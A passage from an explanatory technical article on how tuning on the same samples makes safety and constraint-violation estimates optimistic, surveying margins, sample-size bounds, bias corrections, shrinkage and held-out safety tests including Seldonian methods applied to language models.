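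They also compared their method with one that splits the training data, using one part to adjust the classifier and the other to adjust the penalty. On the census data, the split method stayed within the tolerance only slightly more often than training without a margin, and its error rates varied more. Separate data alone doesn't provide a margin, because the second part still affects the classifier through the penalty, which pushes the cost measured on that part up to the limit.

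### Margins for many candidates

The margin can also take account of the number of candidates. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, study limits on an average cost. To ensure with probability 1 − δ that none of K candidates passes on the sample while its true cost is more than t over the limit, they need about

n ≥ (2σ²/t²) ln(2K/δ)

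samples. Solving for t gives a margin of σ√(2 ln(2K/δ)/n), which is the formula for the bias among K candidates with an extra allowance for confidence. Suppose the true limit is 5% and the developers require a measured rate of 4%. Taking σ² as 0.05 × 0.95, they need about 6,350 runs per version for twenty versions and a δ of 5%. For a million versions they need about 16,600. When the policy has continuous parameters, Wang and Ahmed cover the range of possible policies with a fine grid and count the points on the grid. The required sample then grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

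Luedtke and Ahmed study *chance constraints*, which limit the probability that something goes wrong. If the true limit is ε, they impose a stricter level α on the sample. A bad candidate, with a true rate above ε, measures α or less with probability at most exp(−2n(ε − α)²). Adding up this probability over K candidates gives a sufficient sample size of

n ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2(ε − α)²)

For twenty versions, with levels of 5% and 4%, that is about 30,000 runs, because the inequality behind it allows for the most variable data possible. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) states the result with the exact binomial probability instead, which reduces the number to about 3,700. The assistants and the required confidence are the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from how the number of runs is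 calculated.

If the developers allow no violations at all on the sample, 117 runs are enough. A version with a true violation rate of 5% has only a 0.25% chance of completing 117 clean runs, and across twenty such versions those chances add up to 5%. But this test also rejects many good versions. A version with a true rate of 1% would pass only 31% of the time.

Luedtke and Ahmed measured both effects on a covering problem, in which a planner chooses among 1,000 options to cover 200 needs that may or may not arise. A plan fails if any need arises that it doesn't cover. They could calculate each plan's true failure rate exactly, and they solved ten sampled problems for each setting. The true limit was 5%:

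| Failures allowed on the sample | Sampled cases | Plans truly within 5%, out of 10 | Average true failure rate | Average cost of the plans within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 10.7% | 425.0 |
| 0% | 140 | 8 | 4.2% | 425.6 |
| 0% | 150 | 6 | 4.1% | 427.3 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 | 5.6% | 414.0 |
| 5% | 7,500 | 10 | 4.1% | 414.0 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 8 | 4.4% | 414.0 |

When plans had to meet the 5% failure limit on 1,000 sampled cases, only two of ten attempts produced a plan whose true failure rate was also within the limit. With larger samples, most plans met the limit even without a margin, because the cheapest acceptable plan has a true failure rate of 4.1%, already below 5%. Allowing no failures in the sample worked only with small samples, so the plans were more expensive and their failure rates more erratic.

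In Luedtke and Ahmed's second problem, a shipper with 40 suppliers must decide how much to send to 50 customers before knowing their demand, and must satisfy all of them with 95% probability. When plans were allowed to fail in 5% of the sampled cases, or close to 5%, none actually met the 95% requirement. Luedtke and Ahmed had to lower the sample limit to between 3 and 3.6% to get acceptable plans.

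This is much worse than the breach rate of one half that Xue and colleagues predict. A plausible reason is that the optimizer tunes many quantities. Tuning a single cutoff on n samples raises the average true rate by about 1/n. If fifty delivery totals each did the same, they would add half a percentage point at 10,000 samples, the largest size in the experiment, where the standard error is only 0.22 points. A margin based on the standard error would have set the limit on the samples at about 4.65%, which was probably not low enough. The theorem of Xue and colleagues assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows, so a breach rate of one half is optimistic when there are many parameters relative to the sample size.

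Luedtke and Ahmed didn't use their own formulas to choose the sample sizes, because the resulting problems would have been too large to solve. They tried different levels and checked each shipping plan on 250,000 new samples. Wang and Ahmed also call their formulas overly conservative, and their method includes a search for a margin. They first solve the problem with the original limit and test the result on 50,000 new samples. If the test result isn't at least two standard errors below the limit, they slightly lower the limit used in the optimization and solve again.

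They tried this on a portfolio of 10 to 20 stocks, chosen from 95, with a limit on the average loss in the worst months. They assumed a distribution of returns simple enough to let them calculate the true best portfolio. Across different limits and definitions of a bad month, their portfolios had expected returns 0.5 to 4% below the best possible. Repeating the check until a portfolio passes is itself a mild form of selection, but each new attempt also starts from a stricter limit.

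### Satisfying every sampled case

Control engineers often use the *scenario approach*, which requires a policy to satisfy every sampled case and chooses the best policy that does. The guarantee depends on the number of adjustable parameters, d. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, review the results. In a convex problem, the true violation rate is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of cases n is large enough that

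Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing from i = 0 to d − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability of fewer than d violations in n independent trials, each with violation probability ε.

Suppose engineers tune ten settings of a controller and want 95% confidence that its violation rate is at most 5%. They need 311 cases. A simpler formula, n = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), gives 520, where ε is the acceptable violation rate, δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it, and d is the number of settings. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (Chen and Luedtke, 2019) restates an earlier formula that gives 1,765. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra cases, as the simpler formula gives only 953 when δ is one in a million. Halving the acceptable violation rate doubles the number of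 cases.

The number of parameters matters because it limits the number of *support constraints*, the sampled cases whose removal would change the chosen policy. A convex problem with d parameters has at most d of them. If we draw n + 1 cases and set one aside at random, the policy chosen from the other n can violate that case only if adding it back would change the choice. The case is then a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the n + 1 cases are support constraints, so the average violation rate is at most d/(n + 1). For the controller this is 10/312, or 3.2%. The longer formula gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence rather than on average.

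Many problems have fewer support constraints than parameters. If engineers can prove a lower maximum in advance, they can use it in place of d. Otherwise they can apply Campi and Garatti's later "wait and judge" theorem, which Geng and Xie describe. The engineers solve the problem first, count the support constraints and then calculate the bound. If the controller turned out to have only three support constraints among its 311 cases, the 95% bound on its violation rate would fall from 5% to about 3.4%. If it had all ten, the bound would rise to about 6.9%, because the number was not fixed in advance.

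Satisfying the limit in every sampled case can greatly reduce performance when one or two cases are extreme. Campi and Garatti (2011) allow engineers to discard some cases to improve performance, and calculate how many they must sample to compensate. Cannon (2017) proves tighter bounds for a randomized selection of cases than are available when engineers remove whichever cases improve performance most. One would expect this from the optimizer's curse, since removing the cases that most limit performance is another way of fitting the policy to the sample. Cannon's bounds also cover a second stage in which engineers count violations on additional samples.

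### Large neural networks

Convexity is essential to the limit on support constraints. In a non-convex problem there can be more of them than parameters, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Lam and Li, in *General Feasibility Bounds for Sample Average Approximation via Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, do without convexity by using a measure of how flexible a whole class of policies is. Its *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy to produce every possible pattern of safe and unsafe outcomes. If this dimension is v, then

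n ≥ (4/ε)(v ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ))

clean cases are enough. The guarantee covers every policy in the class that has no violations on the sample, including one from an optimizer that stopped early or got stuck. With a dimension of ten, and 5% for both ε and δ, it requires about 4,680 cases, fifteen times as many as the scenario approach needs for ten parameters. Some classes have an infinite VC dimension, and the formula then gives no guarantee at all.

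For a large network, the required sample becomes impractically large. The simplest method is to count the possible policies. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion versions. Luedtke and Ahmed's result for samples without violations depends only on the logarithm of this number, but it still requires about 1.6 trillion violation-free runs to establish a violation rate below 5%. Yan and colleagues improve another of Luedtke and Ahmed's bounds by many orders of magnitude in an example with ten parameters. Their bound is still exponential in the number of parameters, so the required sample still grows at least in proportion to that number.

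These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Chen and Luedtke's experiments on a planning problem suggest that one of their formulas includes a spurious dependence on problem size. A network trained on far fewer runs may well be safe, but the bounds can't establish that. The standard-error margin can't either, because it relies on large-sample conditions that are far from met when a network has more weights than test runs.

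However, only the part of the policy that the samples shaped counts toward the number of runs required. If developers train the weights on other data, freeze them, and use the new runs only to set the monitor's cutoff, they have tuned one parameter, and the scenario formula requires 59 clean runs for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. If they use the runs to choose among twenty finished versions, they need the 117 clean runs calculated above. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution of situations as real use. Yan and colleagues partly relax the second assumption for an environment that changes over time. They require a policy to be safe in every situation within a certain distance of each sampled one, with larger distances for older samples. To use this method, developers must know how fast the environment can change.

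## Estimating the bias and removing it without new data

Setting runs aside for a test leaves fewer for tuning, which hurts when runs are expensive or when there is little data on each decision. Some methods avoid this by tuning on all the runs, working out how much the in-sample estimate probably understates the risk, and adding that amount back. Instead of new data, the developers need other information, such as how noisy the estimates are or how much the candidates really differ.

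### The effect of each sample on its own cost

When developers tune smooth parameters, each sample pulls the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers its own loss, and the in-sample estimate includes that lowered loss. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (OIC; Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) turns this observation into a correction.

Let h(θ; ξ) be the cost of parameters θ in situation ξ. Let θ* be the parameters that unlimited data would produce, and θ̂ the ones tuned on n samples. In a large sample,

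θ̂ − θ* ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(ξⱼ)

where IF is the *influence function*, which measures how strongly one sample pulls on the parameters. Its average over all situations is zero. To a first approximation, tuning changes the cost of sample i by ∇h(θ*; ξᵢ) · (θ̂ − θ*), where the gradient ∇h is the rate at which the cost changes with each parameter. The average change over the sample is therefore

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇h(θ*; ξᵢ) · IF(ξⱼ)

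When i and j differ, the term combines one sample's gradient with another sample's pull. The samples are independent and the pull averages zero, so these terms average zero too. That leaves n terms out of n², and the total is of order 1/n. The remaining parts of the approximation are nearly the same on the sample as in truth, so they cancel in the comparison:

true cost − in-sample estimate ≈ −(1/n) E[∇h(θ*; ξ) · IF(ξ)]

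OIC estimates the right-hand side from the same samples and adds it to the in-sample figure.

For example, suppose a planner must predict a quantity with variance 100 from 20 samples, and the loss is squared error. The sample mean minimizes the loss on those samples, where its loss averages 95, but its loss on new data averages 105. The formula gives a correction of 2 × 100/20 = 10, which is exactly the difference. The planner doesn't know the true variance and must use the sample variance instead, so the correction averages 9.5 and the corrected loss averages 104.5. OIC therefore estimates the loss of the planner's actual prediction, not the loss of the best possible prediction, which would average 100.

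If the developers simply minimize the average cost, the correction equals trace(H⁻¹J)/n, where H is the curvature of the expected cost and J measures how much the gradients vary between samples. When the cost is the negative log-likelihood of a statistical model and the model is correct, H and J are equal, so the trace is the number of parameters d and the correction is d/n. This gives Akaike's criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to compare models of different sizes. With ten parameters and 500 samples, the correction adds 0.02 to the average cost per sample. OIC extends the idea from model fit to the performance of decisions.

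OIC also allows constraints, but only ones the developers can check exactly, such as a budget. These reduce the bias because they leave the samples less room to move the parameters. The developers can only estimate whether a policy meets a limit on the deletion rate, and Iyengar and colleagues don't work out that case. The derivation doesn't require h to be the quantity being minimized, so one could try using the constraint cost as h, with an influence function that includes the noise in the limit. But their conditions allow kinks in the cost and not jumps, so the cost can't be a plain count of violations.

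### How accurate the correction is

Iyengar and colleagues tested OIC on predictions of wine quality from chemical measurements. They tuned the predictors on squared error and then estimated their performance on a different measure, which counts only large errors. The table compares OIC with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly tunes on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The last column comes from wines they hadn't used for tuning.

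| Predictor | Parameters | Wines used for tuning | In-sample cost | OIC | Cross-validation | Cost on the other wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a penalty on large weights | 13 | 650 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Quadratic | 92 | 650 | 24.2 | 41.0 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Quadratic | 92 | 1,950 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Small neural network | 185 | 1,950 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 37.1 |

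OIC's estimate is too low in every row, and cross-validation's is too high. With 92 parameters and 650 wines, OIC recovers less than half of the shortfall, because the estimated influence function is unreliable when there are many parameters relative to the amount of data. An adjusted version raises the estimate from 41.0 to 50.7, still well short of 62.0. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a safety figure. Iyengar and colleagues advise against using OIC on neural networks with more parameters than the data can determine, which includes any large language model tuned on a few thousand runs.

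Even an accurate bias correction leaves most of the uncertainty in the estimate. In the prediction example, if the quantity follows a bell curve, the in-sample cost has a standard deviation of about 31 across sets of 20 samples, while the bias is only 10. Iyengar and colleagues note that OIC doesn't reduce the estimate's mean squared error. It helps more with comparing policies, because they share most of the noise but differ in bias. In a portfolio experiment with 200 trials, choosing by OIC identified the best value of a tuning setting 65% of the time, compared with 6% for choosing by in-sample cost.

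### Many decisions with little data on each

OIC relies on large samples. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong) presents a way to correct the bias when there are many decisions and only a few measurements for each. To adapt the paper's example, suppose the office assistant's developers must decide which of 100 kinds of task to allow. Allowing a task is worth +1 for 14 kinds and −1 for the other 86. The developers have three noisy measurements of each kind's value, and they allow every kind whose average measurement is positive.

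The policy's estimated value averages 18.36, but its true value averages 2.97, because it allows about 9.5 of the harmful kinds along with 12.5 of the useful ones. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tunes on two measurements and tests on the third, gives −1.86. Developers who trusted that figure would allow nothing. The figure is accurate for a policy tuned on two measurements, whose true value is −1.87, but the actual policy is tuned on three. The method of Gupta and colleagues gives 2.95, close to the true value of 2.97.

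Their correction uses the way the optimum responds to noise. Let V be the estimated value of the best-looking policy. If the estimate for one kind of task rises slightly, V rises by the same amount when the policy allows that kind and stays put when it doesn't, so the slopes of V reveal the policy. Noisier estimates give the optimizer more lucky values to pick from, which raises V. In the simplest case, where the estimates have bell-curve noise with variance v and the policy uses them directly,

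expected overstatement = 2v × (rate at which the average of V grows with v)

In the example, this comes to 0.154 for each kind of task, or 15.4 in total, the difference between 18.36 and 2.97. The developers can't observe the average of V, so they estimate its growth from how sensitive the problem is to small changes in the noise. A smaller step in that calculation makes the correction less biased but more variable.

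The method works best when a problem splits into many nearly separate parts. The errors in the parts then average out, so the relative error shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if the amount of data on each stays the same. Gupta and colleagues also tried it on ambulance dispatch, using records of cardiac arrests in Ontario. As the problem grew, the bias of their estimate went to zero, while that of cross-validation persisted.

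The method assumes that the score is linear in the decisions, that the noise is close to a bell curve, and that the constraints are known exactly, so it also can't handle a limit on estimated harm. Developers could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the score, but then they could correct only the combined score, not the harm estimate itself.

### Pulling the estimates toward a prior

With twenty finished assistants there are no smooth parameters to adjust, and the developers make only one choice, so errors can't average out over many decisions. Smith and Winkler's remedy does work here. Before the test, the developers state what they expect the true rates to look like, and afterwards they move each estimate toward that expectation. If they expect true rates with mean m and standard deviation τ, and each estimate has standard error s, then

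corrected rate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose the assistants' true violation rates now differ a little, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 400 runs each, s is 1.09 points, so w is about 0.17. The lowest of the twenty estimates averages about 2.8%, which is below the 4% limit. The formula corrects it to about 4.6%, which is also the chosen version's average true rate. Picking the lowest estimate requires no further correction, because the developers choose using only the estimates and the corrected rate is already the average true rate among versions with that estimate.

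This correction depends on the prior being right. If the developers expect a mean of 3% because an earlier model behaved that well, the same estimate of 2.8% becomes 3.0%, so the correction barely changes it. If they have the mean right but believe the versions differ by two points instead of half a point, they get 3.3%, and the assistant still passes. A prior that is too narrow makes every version look average, including one that is much worse than the rest.

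With twenty separately tested versions, the developers can check much of this against the data. The mean of the twenty estimates has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is small enough that it would show a prior mean of 3% to be wrong. The spread of the estimates also gives a rough idea of τ. The developers can't make these checks with a single policy from a long training run.

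### When rare large losses dominate

The bias is worse when the measure of harm gives extra weight to extreme losses. One such measure is *entropic risk*, which insurers and financial analysts use:

ρ = (1/α) log E[exp(αL)]

Here L is the loss, and a larger α gives large losses more weight. Suppose a system loses 10 units in one run out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. With α equal to 1, its entropic risk is 3.14. About nine times in ten, a sample of 100 runs contains no failures, and the estimated risk is zero. If the sample contains one failure, the estimate is 5.4. The average estimate is about 0.5, a sixth of the true risk, even with a single policy and no selection.

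The bootstrap, a common way to estimate bias, draws new samples from the observed ones. It can't produce a loss larger than any in the data, so it misses most of the bias here. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the losses. They can calculate the risk of this mixture exactly, so they draw many samples from it, measure how far the estimates fall below the exact value, and use the median shortfall as the correction.

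The correction depends on how the mixture is fitted. The standard fit follows the bulk of the data and still gives too small a correction. One alternative divides the data into groups, calculates the entropic risk in each, and adjusts the mixture until its own samples show a similar spread of risks. Another fits part of the mixture to the largest loss in each group. In simulations, the first alternative came close to the true bias, and the second tended to overestimate it.

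One comparison of the methods used three hypothetical projects whose losses differed only in scale, with 10,000 samples for each estimate. Existing methods, including the bootstrap and OIC, substantially underestimated the risk of the two larger projects. Most of these methods would have led to choosing the largest project, while the new corrections favoured the smallest.

Sadana and colleagues also simulated an insurer setting coverage and premiums for five households with correlated losses. The insurer used cross-validation to decide how cautious to be. It was not cautious enough and charged too little without a correction, but either of the new corrections led it to choose nearly the right amount of caution and lowered its true risk. Testing on held-out data alone doesn't remove the bias, because held-out data is also a finite sample, usually without extreme losses. Sadana and colleagues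 prove that the cross-validated entropic risk is too low on average for the policies it tests.

Their corrections extrapolate from the large losses in the data to larger ones that haven't occurred yet. This is reasonable for floods, where moderate losses provide evidence about severe ones. It wouldn't help with the system in the example, which usually shows 100 identical clean runs, because a fitted curve can't recover a kind of failure that left no trace in the sample.

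### Reusing safety labels and overestimating the risk

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same labelled data to train a safety filter and to judge it. It compensates for the bias by deliberately overestimating the risk, instead of trying to estimate the bias.

The filter sits between an AI model and its actions. The model proposes several actions, and a classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. An optimizer then picks the best action whose probability of being unsafe is below a threshold set by the user. If no action qualifies, the system takes a default action that the user has declared safe, such as braking or declining to answer.

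To calculate that probability, the system runs the classifier on cases with known labels and counts its mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe cases, and the classifier passes 10 of the unsafe ones and 9,000 of the safe ones. If the user says that 5% of proposed actions are unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passed action is unsafe:

(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006%

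This figure is probably too low, because the classifier trained on these same cases. Kim and colleagues therefore add a margin ξ to the classifier's raw output. An unsafe case counts as passed if any output within ξ of the actual one would pass it, and a safe case counts as passed only if every output within ξ would. Suppose this raises the number of passed unsafe cases from 10 to 100 and lowers the number of passed safe cases to 8,500. Suppose also that none of those 100 unsafe cases would pass at every output within ξ. The estimated risk becomes (0.01 × 0.05)/(0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.06%, ten times the original figure.

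The margin is meant to cover situations that resemble the labelled cases without matching them. If the labelled cases are spread densely enough, and the classifier's output changes slowly enough as its input changes, then its output in a new situation is within ξ of its output on at least one labelled case. This holds for any such classifier, however it was trained, so reusing the data doesn't invalidate the bound.

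Kim and colleagues tested their system on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without entering hazard zones. They collected five million safe and five million unsafe cases from each of two trained agents. At its strictest settings, their system had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. PPO-Lag, a standard method that trains with a penalty for collisions, had between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same level of reward. In a test with a small language model, the rate of harmful responses stayed below the chosen thresholds, and the filter increased computation by 18%.

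These results are good evidence that the filter works in the simulator, but weaker evidence for the bound. The three collisions occurred in new simulated runs after training, and those runs amount to a held-out test. The comparison versions without the safety margin also lacked other parts of the method, so it is hard to tell how much the margin contributed. In the language test, another model supplied the safety labels, so the results leave out any harm it missed.

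The guarantee itself rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier's output changes no faster than some known rate as its input changes. For a large neural network, the rate that one can prove is often so high that the margin would reject nearly everything.
- The labelled cases cover the situations the system will meet. Kim and colleagues define a measure of coverage, but it depends on the true distribution of situations, which developers don't know. In the robot experiment, the cases came from agents that later training went on to change.
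- The user knows how common unsafe actions are. If they make up 20% of proposals in the example and not 5%, the risk bound should be about 0.29%, nearly five times the stated figure.
- The default action really is safe.

Coverage can also require many labelled cases. Kim and colleagues prove that the number needed to keep both kinds of classifier error below a level ε is at most proportional to ε^(−2d), where d is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With ten measurements, halving the error could take about a million times as many cases. Like the earlier sample-size formulas, this is an upper limit, and the real requirement may be far smaller.

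### Corrected averages and confidence bounds

A corrected estimate is right only on average, so it gives much less protection than a 95% upper confidence bound. For the monitor's adjustable cutoff, tuned on 400 runs to a measured rate of 5%, a perfect bias correction would add 0.24 percentage points, and the true rate would still be above the corrected figure about 47% of the time. A 95% bound is higher, at about 7.2%, because it also allows for sampling noise.

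When errors are skewed, an estimate can be too high on average but too low most of the time. In the three-project test of Sadana and colleagues, the leave-one-out estimate overstated the entropic risk on average but fell below the true value in more than 75% of the repetitions. A few samples with extreme losses produced very high estimates, which outweighed the many that were too low. Their own correction targets the median, so even if it works perfectly, the reported risk is too low half the time.

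Shrinkage can provide a bound as well as an average, because the prior and the data give a range of plausible true rates. For the assistant with a corrected rate of 4.6%, the 95% upper limit is about 5.4%, but the 95% is only as accurate as the prior. The bound of Kim and colleagues has no confidence level. It holds if the assumptions about coverage, the classifier and the share of unsafe actions are all true, and the method doesn't estimate how likely that is.

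## Testing on held-out samples

Testing a policy on runs that had no influence on it avoids most of these assumptions. It gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's violation rate and an exact upper bound on that rate, whatever the policy is and however the developers tuned it. But it leaves the developers fewer runs for tuning.

### An exact bound from fresh runs

Suppose the developers finish tuning, freeze the assistant and test it on n new runs. Let p be the frozen assistant's true violation rate. Each new run contains a violation with probability p, so the share of runs with violations averages p over repeated tests. This is true even if luck in the tuning runs made the in-sample estimate far too low, because the developers did not use the new runs for tuning.

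If the new runs are independent, the number of violations follows the binomial distribution exactly. When the developers see k violations, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k violations or fewer. The bound falls below the true rate only if the chance of seeing so few violations was at most 5%, so this happens in at most 5% of tests. For 20 violations in 400 runs, this bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is 7.2%, compared with 6.8% from the bell-curve formula. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) compares it with a simpler formula, the Chernoff bound. For 10 violations in 100 runs, at a confidence of 99.9999%, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is 30.5% and the Chernoff bound is 36.3%.

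With no violations the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, 299 clean runs support a limit of 1%. A limit of one in 10,000 takes 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs is three divided by the limit. Each violation raises the requirement:

| Violations seen | Runs needed for a 5% limit | Runs needed for a 1% limit | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
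|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 105,000 |

The developers must pick a row before the test. If they plan 299 runs, see one violation and extend the test to 473, an assistant with a true violation rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The shortest test also fails many good assistants. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% completes 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

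The number of fresh runs needed doesn't depend on the policy's size. A network with 7 billion weights needs 59 clean fresh runs for a 5% limit, whereas the method that counted every possible setting of those weights required 1.6 trillion clean runs for the same limit.

A held-out test can also record how close each run came to a violation. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, tune a decision on one dataset and calibrate it on another. Suppose a robot must keep a certain distance from obstacles. The engineers measure how far it falls short of that distance in each of 99 new runs (a negative number if it stays farther away than required) and sort the results from best to worst. Averaged over possible sets of 99 runs, the next run has at least a 95% chance of being no worse than the 95th result. If that result is negative,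 the robot passes. If it is 10 centimetres, the robot fails and needs roughly that much extra clearance. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many quantities the engineers tuned, but it requires a second dataset.

### A safety test that can return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the held-out test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

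Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is the policy's true constraint cost minus the limit. The probability is over the data. If many teams each drew their own dataset and ran the algorithm, at most a share δ of them should end up with an unacceptable policy.

The requirement applies to the whole algorithm because checking policies one by one isn't enough. If developers allow any policy that passes its own 95% test and then optimize among those, the chance of ending up with an unacceptable one can be as high as 5% times the number of policies, which is 100% for twenty policies.

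A typical Seldonian algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to select a single candidate policy and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". One of Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms uses 20% of the data for selection and 80% for the test.

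Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe because the developers can keep their existing system. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not work where no acceptable fallback exists. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the requirement, so a useful one must find acceptable policies reasonably often.

The 5% applies to all attempts, but the error rate among released policies can be much higher. If a thousand teams each produce an unacceptable candidate, about fifty candidates will pass, and every policy released will be unacceptable. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the candidates are usually acceptable.

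One experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm had records from an initial dosing policy and could replace that policy only if the records gave confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. A standard algorithm estimated every policy's performance from the same records and chose the policy with the highest estimate. Its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, but it still often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the exact bound, no failures in 200 trials implies a failure rate below 1.5%, at least in the simulator.

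In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. The researchers also tested classifiers under five definitions of fairness, and two existing fairness methods each violated at least one of them.

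### Why the candidate needs a margin of its own

If candidate selection only requires an assistant to meet the limit, the safety test will usually reject the result. Suppose the limit is 5% and the safety test has 2,500 runs. With the standard-error margin, an assistant passes if it has at most 108 violations, or about 4.3%. An optimizer that applies this threshold to the selection runs will choose the most useful assistant that measures 4.3% on them. That assistant's true rate is about 4.3% or slightly higher, so it passes the fresh test at most about half the time.

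UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, a tutorial on the method, doubles the width of the margin during selection. The predicted bound is

average cost on the selection data + 2 × t × σ̂/√n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the cost, n is the size of the safety test and t comes from Student's t distribution. The assistant must now measure 3.75% or less during selection. If selection also uses 2,500 runs and the optimism bias is small, the assistant passes about 86% of the time. It also does less useful work than one at 4.3%. The factor of two is a rule of thumb, and a very flexible policy tuned on few runs may need more.

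Changing this factor can't invalidate the safety test, because the test uses separate data. If the factor is too small, the developers will often get no policy.

### Seldonian training of a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the design to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a margin, below a limit. The margin has one term for the noise in each training batch, which they multiply by four, and another for the noise in the safety test, which they multiply by two.

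Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with training sets of 1,000 prompts, allowing a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and it never returned one. The trials were not independent, because the training sets were resampled from the same data. If the trials had been independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the 10% target. Every candidate model passed its safety test, so the trials show that the training margin worked, but they include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

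In a single comparison with five limits, the method met all five, while an earlier method without the margin or the test failed the two strictest. The comparison used 72,000 prompts for training and held out 4,000 for the safety test. The guarantee covers the average score from the learned harm model, so it leaves out any harm that model can't detect. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training.

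### Counting the training cases as evidence too

The tuning data can also contribute to the bound if a theorem limits how far the optimizer could have exploited it. For convex scenario programs, the "wait and judge" theorem does this by counting support constraints. The controller with three support constraints among 311 cases had a bound of 3.4%. Shang and You combine the number of support constraints with the number of violations in a validation test.

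Suppose a controller has k support constraints among N training cases, and its true violation rate is v. The support constraints alone determine the controller, so it satisfies the other N − k training cases with probability (1 − v)^(N−k). It violates exactly l of M new cases with probability C(M, l) vˡ (1 − v)^(M−l). If v is high, good results on both sets are unlikely. For example, 60 validation cases without a violation support an upper limit of only 4.9% on their own. But a controller with a true rate of 3.4% would pass all 60 only 13% of the time, so passing them is still evidence that the rate is lower than 3.4%.

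The combined bound is never higher than the one from support constraints alone. Shang and You tried it on a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft. Most of the information came from the support constraints when there were few validation cases, and from the validation test when there were many. Like the "wait and judge" theorem, the combined bound requires a convex problem.

### A thousand candidates and a million new cases

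When new cases take little compute to simulate, developers can test many candidates on a very large sample. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in which a plan must work in, say, 99% of cases. Sample average approximation soon produces a problem too large to solve, so the paper's method, ACCESS, solves many small ones instead.

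ACCESS draws 1,000 cases and solves a separate problem for each. Each problem has two settings, one that tightens the constraints and one that mixes the sampled case with the average case. For each case, a search tries 15 combinations of these settings, scores the resulting plans on 10,000 simulated cases, and keeps the best plan that appears to meet the requirement. ACCESS then checks the surviving plans, up to 1,000, on a million new cases and picks the best one that passes.

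That last step selects among many plans on one test set, so a certified version adds a margin of

√(ln(N/δ) / (2M))

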